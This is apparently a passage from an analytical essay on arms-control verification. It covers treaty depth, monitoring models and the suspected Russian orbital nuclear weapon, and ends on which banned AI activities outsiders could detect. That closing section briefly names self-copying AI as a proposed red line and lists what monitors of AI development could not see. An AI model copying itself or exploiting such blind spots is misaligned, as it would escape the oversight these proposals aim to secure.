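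They then look at real agreements. The American–Soviet agreement of 1972 on offensive missiles, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze each side's land-based launchers at about the number it already had or was building. The follow-up treaty, SALT II, cut launchers and bombers but allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. In world trade, by contrast, governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s and also made retaliation against violators almost automatic. Under the old trade rules, the parties had authorised sanctions only once. This is good evidence that governments expected deeper promises to need more enforcement, though it cannot show how many would have cheated without that enforcement.

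Late Cold War agreements are a harder case for Downs and colleagues. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of missiles, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty, START, cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent. Neither had much provision for punishing violations. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of these cuts might have happened without the treaties. That may be true, but if any deep treaty can later be reclassified as shallow, no evidence could count against their theory. Both treaties also had inspectors, so they do not show that states will accept deep cuts without inspection.

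Chayes and Chayes had already granted that governments may weaken a treaty's terms when they doubt that others will obey it, but they see a weak treaty as a possible first step. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation in research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol halved the permitted use of the main damaging gases by 2000, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out completely. Downs and colleagues answer that most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified the protocol, and cite research finding that polluters were already prepared to make them. Their objection seems weaker against the complete phase-out, which required cuts twice as large.

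Depth is especially hard to measure for a preemptive ban. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty with conditions when it was signed, or with the trend before it. If nobody yet has the technology, both methods give a depth of zero, even if the ban will later require its members to give up a great deal. The 1899 balloon ban was shallow when governments signed it but would have been deep by 1914 had it lasted. Sometimes an army's written plans show what it would have built without a ban, as with the Americans' rifle-mounted laser, but more often a historian has to guess.

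### Monitoring that reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom let inspectors in to check for cheating because inspectors who can find a forbidden weapon may also learn how to attack the country that admits them. This risk can prevent an agreement even though an arms race costs both sides money and, with good enough monitoring, neither would need to trust the other.

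The model has two states, A and B. A monitors B, which may secretly develop a new weapon. Under a deal, A makes concessions and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, the concessions stop and the two return to an arms race or a war. B also chooses whether to open up to inspectors. If it stays closed, A has only its own intelligence to rely on.

In each period, B's secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding, and success at once becomes public. If the programme has not yet succeeded, A has a chance τ of noticing it. The programme costs B an amount k. The weapon would leave B better off by M than if A had caught and punished it, and S is the most that A can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the small discount the model applies to future gains, B has no reason to cheat if

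(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λM − k.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, M is 100, k is 2 and S is 40. The right side is then 18, and A needs at least a 31 per cent chance of noticing the programme in each period. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the weapon were worth only 50, the right side would fall to 8, and the deal would hold with no monitoring at all.

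Opening up to inspection creates a second condition, the security requirement. A might use what its inspectors learn to attack B or to arm more effectively, and B could expel the inspectors and start arming openly. If the two states together expect more from these options than the total benefits of peace, no division of those benefits will satisfy both. This limits how far B can open up.

| Chance that A's own intelligence notices | Chance of notice at the most openness B can safely allow | Result if A needs 31% |
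|---|---|---|
| 40% | Irrelevant | A deal without inspectors |
| 10% | 60% | A deal with inspectors |
| 10% | 20% | No deal |

The bottom row of the table gives Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. They argue that two states could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value. In an appendix, they obtain similar results for two states that can both arm.

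Their historical evidence fits the model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. The powers could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft. France wanted inspections in any such agreement, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover its shortage of war supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

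The INF Treaty shows that states can accept inspections when negotiators reduce the risk of exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The eventual treaty limited access to missile factories and used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing details of permitted ones.

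Iraq after 1991 is one example. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service, where work on weapons of mass destruction could have been hidden, but this access would also have helped the Americans who were trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the visits, and the United States took that as a sign of guilt. It invaded in 2003, but Iraq had no such weapons. The model leaves out this kind of mistake, since A can miss a programme but never sees one that does not exist.

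The naval treaties also show that states can sign limits and then break them. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Coe and Vaynman also cite Kaufman, but for the American view that capital ships were easy to count and hard to hide. Both can be right, because a spy on shore can count ships without being able to weigh them. The model explains quite well which limits governments agreed to, but it is less good at explaining whether they kept them.

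The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit matches the top row of the table, since American officials trusted their own intelligence to reveal any force large enough to matter. The Biological Weapons Convention is a problem for the theory. The Soviet Union was strongly tempted to cheat and satellites could not see inside a laboratory, so under the theory there should have been no deal. Coe and Vaynman can reply that their theory depends on what governments believed at the time, and that American officials underestimated the temptation. That would explain why the United States signed, but it also means that a ban can fit the theory while one party is already breaking it.

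Coe and Vaynman also exclude cases in which B would not arm even without a deal, calling them uninteresting. These may be the most common cases for preemptive bans, so their model does little to explain the bans on blinding lasers or weather weapons if hardly anyone wanted those weapons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also sees proving compliance without helping foreign spies as a central technical problem, but he thinks we must first ask why adversaries would want to negotiate at all.

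### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

The severity of this conflict depends heavily on the technology, including how closely its military version resembles the civilian one. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons that could do similar damage. A warship is large and looks nothing like a ferry, while malicious code can sit on an ordinary computer. The similarity between military and civilian technology also helped defeat limits on aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

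Inspecting a technology may also expose other things that its owner wants to hide. Inspectors at a civilian reactor in a country with a free press learn little that outsiders do not already know, but inspectors at a factory run by a secretive state's army might learn how good its other weapons are, how widespread corruption is or which officers dislike the government.

These two considerations need not go together. A missile is easy to recognise, but the factory it leaves may also make secret permitted missiles, which is why the sensor at the gate helped. A vaccine plant resembles a weapons factory and has its own secrets, so inspectors need more access where granting it is riskiest. This helps explain why the talks on inspecting biological laboratories failed.

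An independent inspectorate can help if it reports only whether a state is complying. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, relies on an international organisation that carries out routine and special inspections, according to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai's comparison of how treaties gather information. But a state has to believe that the inspectors will not pass its secrets to an enemy. Saddam Hussein had reason to doubt this, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

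### Norms and stigma

The explanations so far assume that governments weigh gains and losses. Another explanation is that some weapons come to seem unacceptable, so officials stop considering them. In this account, using such a weapon breaks a norm (a shared standard of proper conduct) and brings stigma (the disgrace of breaking that standard). If so, an army might give up a useful weapon even if nobody could detect or punish its use.

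Chayes and Chayes give a milder version. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence with no treaty in place, the United States would have built something in response. Building the same defence in breach of the 1972 treaty would also have caused outrage and damaged the whole relationship. An act thus has worse consequences for a state that has made a legal promise not to do it. A government weighing its own interests can take that into account, so this version is compatible with explaining compliance by incentives. Simmons also observes that scholars who stress shared norms do not rule out coercion as a way of spreading them.

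The stronger version makes different predictions. States that never joined a ban should also hold back, because they would be disgraced whether or not they had signed. They should hold back even against enemies who cannot retaliate. Officials should reject the weapon in private as wrong, before anyone has worked out whether it would be useful. And the restraint should last even if the weapon improves.

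Gas is a poor example of restraint without fear of retaliation, since Italy and Japan used it on opponents who had none. A better example is the American commander in Somalia who refused to let his troops use lasers to dazzle people, even though the local militias could not have retaliated in kind, but one officer's moral objection is weak evidence about armies in general.

A state's silence or denial about a weapons program is easy to mistake for restraint. In 1993, Chayes and Chayes noted that even the states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not openly tested or acknowledged nuclear weapons, and took this as a sign of the treaty's influence. Five years later, India and Pakistan both held open tests. The norm against nuclear weapons may have persuaded them to be discreet for a while, but it had not stopped them from preparing.

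West and Doucet (2022) write in *A Security Regime for Outer Space* that norms are an essential part of compliance and that verification is only one of several tools. They analysed the texts of 56 arms agreements and held workshops with experts. These methods show which arrangements negotiators have chosen and which ones experts value, but not how a government would have behaved without the norms.

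### Counting treaties and counting breaches

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. From highest to lowest, these are verification by an independent body, self-reporting by states, consultation, and no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about fifty, have no oversight, making this the largest group. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

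Wan and colleagues' article came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, and it has some flaws. In one heading, they write that 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight, but the figure is a share of agreements, which vary enormously in how many weapons they cover. They also list SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat SALT I as a deal that each side monitored with its own satellites. Similar disagreements could change the level assigned to other treaties.

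The count shows that bans without inspectors are a normal kind of arms agreement, but it doesn't measure compliance. Wan and colleagues consider such treaties fragile, but the INF Treaty had inspectors for its first thirteen years and still collapsed.

Wan and colleagues attribute the decline of verification to a loss of mutual trust. Coe and Vaynman would disagree, since in their model good monitoring substitutes for trust. Elsewhere in their article, Wan and colleagues come closer to that view, observing that the most durable verification systems arose between adversaries who feared secret cheating and had no other way to detect it.

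A dataset that measured compliance would have to record which commitments became inconvenient for a state, as well as how many the state broke. Suppose a state makes 1,000 commitments, 40 become inconvenient, and it breaks half of those 40. It has kept 98 per cent of its commitments overall but only 50 per cent of the inconvenient ones. The second figure is far more useful for judging a ban on a valuable technology.

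Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign policy and identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which the government had to seriously consider breaking an inconvenient commitment. They take this as a sign that wilful violation is rare, though Downs and colleagues could take it as a sign that the United States seldom promises anything difficult. We would learn more from what the government did in those cases than from how many there were.

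### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Most breaches come from unclear rules or weak administration, and end after discussion or help | Many clear, deliberate and profitable breaches |
| Shallow promises | Compliance falls as a ban becomes more costly to keep, unless penalties rise | States keep costly bans although penalties are weak |
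| Transparency against security | States sign bans without inspectors only where they think intelligence is good enough for the temptation | Governments knowingly sign such bans on tempting weapons they cannot monitor |
| Norms and stigma | Non-members also hold back, even from harming people who cannot retaliate | Restraint ends as soon as retaliation is no longer a danger |

A breach by itself seldom decides between these explanations. Biopreparat is strong evidence against the view that states generally comply in good faith, but it is consistent with the view that states break demanding promises when penalties are weak, and with the view that one government secretly defied a strong norm. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to know what officials wanted before the ban and what they said to one another afterwards. They have many such records from the US government in the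 1960s but few from the Soviet government.

Differences between treaty members and non-members are easier to observe. If non-members build a weapon while members with similar armies do not, the legal promise probably matters. If neither group builds it, a non-member that had a practical use for the weapon, could afford it and still refused to build it would suggest stigma rather than lack of interest.

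A large rise in the value of something already banned would be the best test of these explanations. Lack of demand would no longer protect the ban, so good faith or stigma would have to hold states back on their own. Early aircraft became far more useful, but by then most of the great powers were no longer bound by a balloon declaration. The orbital weapons ban has lasted much longer. Few armed forces depended on satellites when states agreed to it in 1967, but West and Doucet write that almost every military operation since the 1990s has relied on them. A weapon that could destroy many satellites at once is therefore worth more to some governments now than it was in 1967.

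## 2022–2026: the suspected Russian breach of the orbital weapons ban

The United States says Russia is developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear bomb and explode it among other satellites. Russia denies this. By early December 2026 nobody had reported the satellite in orbit, so the accusation concerns a possible future breach. The case is a hard test of the 1967 ban because one of its parties may now have a good military reason to break it.

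### Kosmos 2553 and the quarrel of 2024

In early February 2022, less than three weeks before it invaded Ukraine, Russia launched the satellite Kosmos 2553 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Operators normally reserve that region for satellites that no longer work. The unusual orbit immediately caught the American military's attention, according to HuffPost's *Europa alza la voz por el programa nuclear de Putin*, a summary of a paper by SWP, a foreign-policy research institute in Berlin.

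Russia says the satellite Kosmos 2553 tests how materials and electronics withstand radiation. The American government doubts this because it thinks the radiation in that orbit is high, but not high enough to justify such tests. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, cites a different Russian explanation, that the satellite is part of a radar surveillance system.

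American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Kosmos 2553 carries no nuclear weapon but tests the non-nuclear parts of a future one, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia Made Alarming Spacecraft Launch Before Ukraine Invasion*. German security sources now think it probably tested how radiation from a nuclear explosion would affect satellites, according to The Vanguard USA's *German Media* (2026). On either account, the satellite did not itself breach the treaty.

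The suspicion became public early in 2024, when Mike Turner, chair of the US House intelligence committee, asked the government to declassify what it knew. The White House said that it was aware of the Russian plans and that Russia had not deployed anything. In February President Putin said Russia was categorically against putting nuclear weapons in space. In May his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the American claims "fake news".

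In July Lieutenant General Jeff Kruse, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said that American intelligence had tracked Russia's intention for almost a decade and that the Russians were "getting close" (Pravda Ukrainy, *Russia, China taking space into dangerous territory, US says*). A year later the DIA wrote that it had only recently been able to judge Russia's progress more precisely (Defence Industry Europe, *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia’s counterspace developments and weapons of mass destruction*). For most of that decade, then, the agency seems to have known more about Russia's intention than about what it had built.

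Also in 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming that parties to the space treaty must not place nuclear weapons in orbit. China abstained. In December the General Assembly voted to reaffirm the treaty, and Russia voted against that too, according to the Greek news site Dnews. Russia's votes are grounds for suspicion but weak evidence of what it was building, because governments also vote against texts when they dislike another clause or the rival who wrote them. SWP (2025) could not tell whether Russia only wanted to keep the option of an armed satellite or had a settled programme to deploy one.

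### The reports of October and November 2026

On 26 October 2026 the DIA published an unclassified survey of threats in space, based on information up to July. The agency wrote that Russia "is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon". It warned that such a weapon could suddenly disable thousands of satellites belonging to many countries, according to the Space.com article *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026).

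Four weeks later, on 23 November, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that a satellite called Sputnik-S, intended to carry a nuclear warhead, had stood fully built near Moscow for several years. Western intelligence agencies had warned in early November that Russia could put it into space within 60 days, or by the first days of January 2027. The German military's space command thought a launch was possible in December.

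The DIA's "developing" and the Germans' "fully built" do not match well. Both could be right if the satellite is finished but another part of the system is not, or if the DIA preferred a cautious word. Nobody has publicly explained the difference.

The wording of the warnings matters even more. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that the German stories lost the original language of probability. Some passages say Russia could launch the satellite, and others say Western services assume that it intends to. Intent depends on a decision in the Kremlin, which is much harder to discover than readiness. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite*, reported that the services had concluded Russia "plans" to launch in 2026.

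Dozens of outlets repeated the story, nearly all relying on the same German investigation. Bloomberg did some checking of its own, and people familiar with the matter confirmed that some NATO countries had received the reports. That confirmation is good evidence that the warnings exist, but it adds no evidence that they are correct.

The German government would not discuss details. stol.it's *Merz* (2026) quotes the government's spokesman as taking the reports very seriously but seeing no "immediate threat" for the moment. He also said the national security council had met on 3 November to consider, among other things, a changed security situation in space.

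Russia's embassy in Berlin told the three news organisations that it knew nothing of the events described and called the allegations part of a propaganda campaign, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the reports were hard to take seriously because they contained so many supposed possibilities and unknown sources, according to the Hungarian site Origo's *Már decemberben atomfegyvert juttathat Oroszország a világűrbe* (2026). His complaint about the sources is fair, but he would presumably have dismissed the reports even if they were true.

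Russia carried out at least two military launches from Plesetsk, its northern spaceport, in the five weeks after the warnings. Podvig (2026), in *Glonass satellite in orbit*, identifies the payload of 7 November as a navigation satellite. Global Times' *Russia launches Soyuz-2.1b rocket with military spacecraft* (2026) reports that on 3 December the defence ministry announced a launch of spacecraft "in the interests of the Russian Defense Ministry", without naming them. The same day a Russian company, Bureau 1440, said it had launched a third batch of Rassvet communications satellites, a rival to SpaceX's Starlink, but it did not say how many, according to Mediasat's *Russia’s Starlink rival* (2026). There is no sign that Sputnik-S was among them, but the announcements alone do not allow an outsider to rule it out.

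### What would count as a breach

Article IV bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not building them, so Russia was still complying with the treaty when the German reports appeared, even if everything in them was true. The German foreign office accordingly said that stationing such a weapon *would be* a blatant breach. Space.com wrote that Russia was developing the satellite despite its obligations, which wrongly suggests that building one is already illegal.

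Russia could also launch Sputnik-S without a warhead, as the Soviet Union did with its orbital missiles in 1967, and not violate the treaty. It would break the treaty only when it put an armed satellite in orbit. According to the warnings, the weapon would be ready for use shortly afterwards, and Presse Augsburg says there would then be hardly any effective countermeasure. Once other governments could point to a breach, they would therefore have almost no time to prevent the danger.

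Germany and its partners have put a resolution to the General Assembly that also calls on states not to develop such weapons. A ban on development would make a state's actions illegal earlier, while other governments could still respond. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and violations of a binding ban on development would be hard to detect, as they are with the ban on making biological weapons, because the work happens indoors.

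### Why one bomb is worth more than it was

In the 1960s, the United States judged that a single bomb in orbit hardly mattered, but it was assuming a target on the ground. A bomb meant for satellites would have many more targets now than it would have had before about 2020.

Armed forces used to put most of their space equipment on a few large satellites, which an enemy could attack one at a time. A constellation spreads the work over thousands of cheap satellites. Antje Nötzold of Chemnitz University of Technology, quoted in ZDFheute's *Russland bedroht Militär-Satelliten*, says that losing one or two Starlink satellites matters much less than losing a large one. The United States adopted constellations partly for this reason.

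Constellations therefore make ordinary anti-satellite missiles less useful, because each missile destroys only one satellite. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, argued in October 2026 that Russia probably cannot build enough missiles in the short or medium term to shoot down American satellites one by one. He saw strong reasons for Russia to place nuclear weapons in space eventually. Dagens PS's *Ryskt kärnvapen i rymden inom veckor*, which reports his argument, puts a third of all satellites in low orbit at about 3,600. Russia would need about 3,600 missiles to disable that many, even if every one hit.

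X-rays and gamma rays from a nuclear explosion in orbit immediately damage satellites within its line of sight. Charged particles trapped by Earth's magnetic field then continue to damage satellites that pass through them, as the Starfish Prime test showed.

Estimates of the first stage of the damage are fairly close. Huber (2026) writes in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* that a single explosion would promptly reach about 20 per cent of the low-orbit region. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, expects about a third of satellites in low orbit to fail within hours or days.

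The estimates disagree much more about what happens next. Whiting thinks the remaining satellites would fail over the following months. The nuclear researcher Sébastien Philippe and his colleagues modelled a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres up and found that 25 per cent of the affected satellites would have failed after one day, 78 per cent after three and 98 per cent after a week. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the study, according to HeadTopics' *Russischer Nuklearsatellit Sputnik S und Gefahren für Satellitenflotten*. The outcome also depends on where the bomb goes off and how well the satellites are protected. An operator might be able to replace some of its satellites over several months, but not within a week. Huber warns that trapped radiation is hard to predict, and that American planners have historically left such effects out of their damage calculations.

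A nuclear explosion in orbit would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites. Bleddyn Bowen of Durham University told Bloomberg that the superpowers had largely dropped the idea of such a weapon because its effects were so indiscriminate, and he dismissed the Russian project as nuclear sabre-rattling. An explosion would harm Russia more if it reaches its planned 292 Rassvet satellites by 2030. But in November 2026 it had about 30, while Starlink had thousands, so Russia had much less to lose than the United States.

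The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, takes the project more seriously. Its *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes real Russian investment in making low orbit unusable during a nuclear conflict. Huber adds another possible motive: a government facing effective missile defences might prefer to have its bomb in orbit before a war rather than launch it on a missile once war came.

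Nearly all Western intelligence services think Moscow mainly wants the deterrent effect of such a satellite, according to Dnews. If they are right, the simple model of cheating used for earlier bans fits badly, because it assumes that a cheat wants to avoid detection. A weapon meant to frighten an enemy is of little use unless the enemy believes it exists, so Russia might gain from being suspected while denying everything in public. Better surveillance would then do little to deter the launch, and only a heavier penalty or a less useful weapon would do so.

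### Finding a warhead by its neutrons

Even governments that can track every launch have no proven way to tell whether a satellite carries a warhead. Areg Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has calculated how a small satellite might detect one in the orbit that Kosmos 2553 uses.

That orbit passes through the inner Van Allen belt, a zone where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. These protons come indirectly from cosmic rays, which can knock neutrons outwards when they hit the upper atmosphere. If a neutron decays on its way, it leaves a proton that the field captures. The fastest protons are most plentiful roughly 1,800 to 3,700 kilometres above the magnetic equator.

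A thermonuclear warhead contains a heavy uranium case. When a fast proton hits uranium it knocks out neutrons, a process called spallation. Danagoulian uses a formula in which each proton releases

50 × (E − 0.12)

neutrons, where E is its energy in billions of electronvolts. A proton with an energy of 1 releases 44. He calculates that a warhead in this orbit would give off about 91 billion neutrons in roughly six hours. The natural radiation does the probing, and the inspecting satellite only has to catch what comes out.

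His detector would have a volume of nine litres. It would consist of two flat arrays, one behind the other, and could determine the direction of any neutron that hit both. Because the inspecting satellite would fly below its target, the detector could discard neutrons rising from the atmosphere. Thin layers of diamond would register protons and electrons so that these could be discarded too.

The signal is very faint. At a distance of 4 kilometres, about seven of the warhead's neutrons would cross the detector in an hour, and the detector would count roughly one in 240 of them. That comes to one count every day and a half, or five in a little over a week. If the average is five, the chance of counting none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. Danagoulian gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one count after 7.2 days.

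One neutron would be enough because he expects the background to produce fewer than 0.011 false counts in that time. If the true background were a hundred times greater, it would produce about one false count each week, and a single count would prove nothing.

The number of neutrons that reach the detector falls with the square of the distance, so the same test would take about 45 days at 10 kilometres. Danagoulian thinks governments would tolerate an inspector 4 to 10 kilometres away, because American, Russian and Chinese satellites have passed one another at such distances without a serious crisis. In 2023, for example, a Chinese satellite came within 10 kilometres of other countries' spacecraft several times, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026).

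The method depends on the belt's fast protons, and a warhead a few hundred kilometres up, where most satellites fly, would meet far fewer of them. The detector would therefore help against Sputnik-S only if Russia chose a high orbit like that of Kosmos 2553. If American officials are right that Kosmos 2553 is unarmed, a detector flying beside it for a week should find no neutrons. That result would support their account of what the satellite carries but would not settle the dispute over its purpose.

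### Inspecting 7,852 satellites

Patrick Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, considers a warhead hidden in a large constellation, either inside one of the satellites or disguised as one. His example is Starlink, which had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. Russian and Chinese analysts regard Starlink as a military system, so he doubts that checking only a few suspicious satellites would satisfy them.

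Most of these satellites fly where natural radiation is too weak, so his inspectors would bring their own radiation source. A laser would accelerate electrons to almost a billion electronvolts. Light from a second laser pulse would bounce off the electrons as a narrow beam of photons with energies of up to about 16 million electronvolts. These photons can split uranium or plutonium nuclei, releasing neutrons.

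The metal in an ordinary satellite also gives off neutrons under such a beam, but nearly all of them are fast. In a warhead, the high explosive around the nuclear core slows many of the neutrons down. Inspectors can therefore look for slow neutrons, which Huber's simulations show in large numbers when a warhead is present and not at all from an empty satellite.

At 4.4 kilometres, the beam is just wide enough to cover the side of a Starlink satellite. Huber calculates that no satellite would receive more than 1 per cent of the radiation it picks up naturally over five years. Physicists have demonstrated electron beams close to the ones he needs, though not with all the required properties at once, and nobody has yet qualified a suitable laser for use in space.

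Inspecting every satellite within five years, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead, would take 69 inspector craft that fly alongside their targets. Four larger craft that fire as they pass, supported by 16 inspectors, could do the same. Inspecting a random tenth of the constellation would take only 17 inspectors, or two craft in the most favourable design.

The price of sampling is a lower chance of success. A given warhead has a 10 per cent chance of being in the sample and, if it is there, a 90 per cent chance of being noticed. The chance of finding it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that it escapes is 0.91. If a state has hidden five warheads, the chance that the inspectors find at least one is

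1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.376,

which Huber gives as 37 per cent. The same method yields the other figures in this table.

| Share of satellites inspected | One warhead | Five warheads | Twenty-five warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 38% | 91% |
| 25% | 23% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Sampling is good at detecting a large hidden force, as American intelligence was in the 1960s, but bad at detecting a single bomb, which may be enough to attack satellites. By the earlier formula for deterrence, a 38 per cent chance of detection deters cheating if the loss from being caught is about 1.7 times the gain from cheating. If the chance is 9 per cent, the loss has to be ten times the gain.

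The figures for several warheads would be lower if a state shielded them all from the beam in the same way. A full inspection also takes five years, so a state could launch a bomb and use it before the inspectors arrived.

Even a low false-alarm rate would be a problem with so many satellites. At a hypothetical rate of one in a thousand, a full survey of Starlink would wrongly flag about eight harmless satellites. Inspectors would have to re-examine any flagged satellite before anyone took the matter to the Security Council.

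### Proposals for checking Article IV

Both studies are simulations, but their methods have different political requirements. Danagoulian's detector sends out no beam and needs no permission, so a government could use it as one of its own national technical means. Washington has at least stated an interest in detection, since Danagoulian quotes a White House executive order on the importance of detecting and countering "any placement of nuclear weapons in space".

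Evidence from such a detector would probably convince the country that built it and perhaps its allies. Russia could claim that the Americans had misinterpreted the five neutrons or fabricated the data. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing the detector's design and the expected background before making any accusation, or by asking a country outside the dispute to operate a second detector.

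Huber's scheme requires a negotiated agreement, because inspectors would irradiate other states' satellites and have to coordinate long, close approaches with the owners. Agreeing to this would be a large concession. The United States refused in the 1960s to let anyone examine its spy satellites, and a constellation that carries military traffic may hold similar secrets. Inspecting satellites on the ground before launch would be far simpler than inspecting them in orbit, but it would bring foreign inspectors even closer to the equipment.

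An inspecting satellite can also resemble an attacker. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian anti-satellite prototypes launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and says the last four entered orbits that matched those of American national security satellites. The owner of a satellite may not be able to tell whether a craft following a few kilometres behind it is counting neutrons or waiting for orders to attack. The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between openness and security therefore applies to the inspecting satellites as well as to the information they collect.

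Russia and China have proposed their own commitment not to be the first to place weapons in space. The DIA called it unverifiable in its 2026 survey, according to The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026). The criticism is reasonable, although Article IV, which Washington defends, has no verification either. Neutron detectors could help to check a ban on nuclear weapons but not a ban on all weapons, since a laser or a satellite built to ram others contains no uranium. The United States also now has less reason to want the wider ban. In September 2026 its air force secretary said the country had put a weapon of its own in orbit, but did not disclose what the weapon could do.

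Much of the money is going into military responses. Germany plans to spend €35 billion on space by 2030, and its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has urged NATO allies to consider offensive weapons in orbit. Origo reports that a representative of one of the Bundeswehr's space organisations said protecting satellites against a nuclear blast would be extremely expensive, and suggested developing the means to neutralise hostile satellites instead. This might deter some attacks, but it may not work against an armed Sputnik-S, because Russia might be able to detonate the bomb remotely as an interceptor approached, as Ukraine's Channel 24 points out.

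### What intelligence can settle in public

Launches and orbits are the easiest facts to establish. In June 2026 the American analyst Jonathan McDowell announced that one of 16 newly launched Rassvet satellites had probably failed and fallen into the atmosphere. A Russian newspaper reported the loss three days later, according to Channel 24. If Russia sent an unusual military satellite to an unusual height, independent observers would very likely notice, as the American military did with Kosmos 2553.

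They could not see the warhead, and the public cannot check a claim about a building near Moscow that may come from an informant or an intercepted conversation no government will reveal. American intelligence was wrong about Iraq in 2003 but right in the 1980s to suspect the Soviet biological programme, which many experts doubted. Readers therefore cannot use these precedents to decide what to believe about Sputnik-S.

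Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 80 per cent sure an armed satellite is ready, and thinks that if it is, Russia has a 30 per cent chance of launching it by early January. If January arrives without a launch, her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74.

A December without a launch would barely change her mind, because the warnings were about what Russia could do. It would be stronger evidence against a firm prediction that Russia was about to launch, which is one reason Lewis regrets the missing words.

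If Russia launched a weapon without announcing it, the breach would be even harder to prove. Russia could describe the satellite as scientific, as it did in 2022, and the United States could hardly disprove this without exposing its sources. An explosion would be the only conclusive public evidence of a breach until somebody builds an instrument like Danagoulian's and flies it close enough to the satellite.

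Even if a breach were proven, Russia might not face a penalty. P. J. Blount, a space lawyer at Durham University, notes that international law has no strong means of enforcement and that Russia could veto any measure in the Security Council. Kruse similarly said in 2024 that the Russians would not slow down "until there's repercussions".

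## 2022–2026: which banned AI activities outsiders could detect

Some of the AI activities that campaigners want to ban would be about as easy to notice as a military satellite, which amateur astronomers can follow even though they cannot see what is inside it. These activities need large buildings full of computers that use as much electricity as a town. Others would be harder to notice because they need only a few ordinary computers.

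### The proposed red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement. According to *Global call for AI red lines*, an online encyclopedia entry, the letter does not call for specific red lines. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gives two examples of what a red line could forbid: AI that impersonates a human being and AI that copies itself.

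Other proposals would limit how developers make AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict dangerous research and how much computing anyone may use to train a model. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. Many governments also want to ban some weapons that choose their own targets.

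| Forbidden activity | What outsiders could observe | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | Buildings, cooling equipment, power use, chip purchases | Which program the chips are running |
| A forbidden use or behaviour of a finished model | Its effects on the public, if it has any | Private use and tests inside a company or ministry |
| An autonomous function in a weapon | The weapon, its sensors and perhaps its radio signals | Whether a person or the software chose the target |

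### How large a data centre has to be before satellites find it

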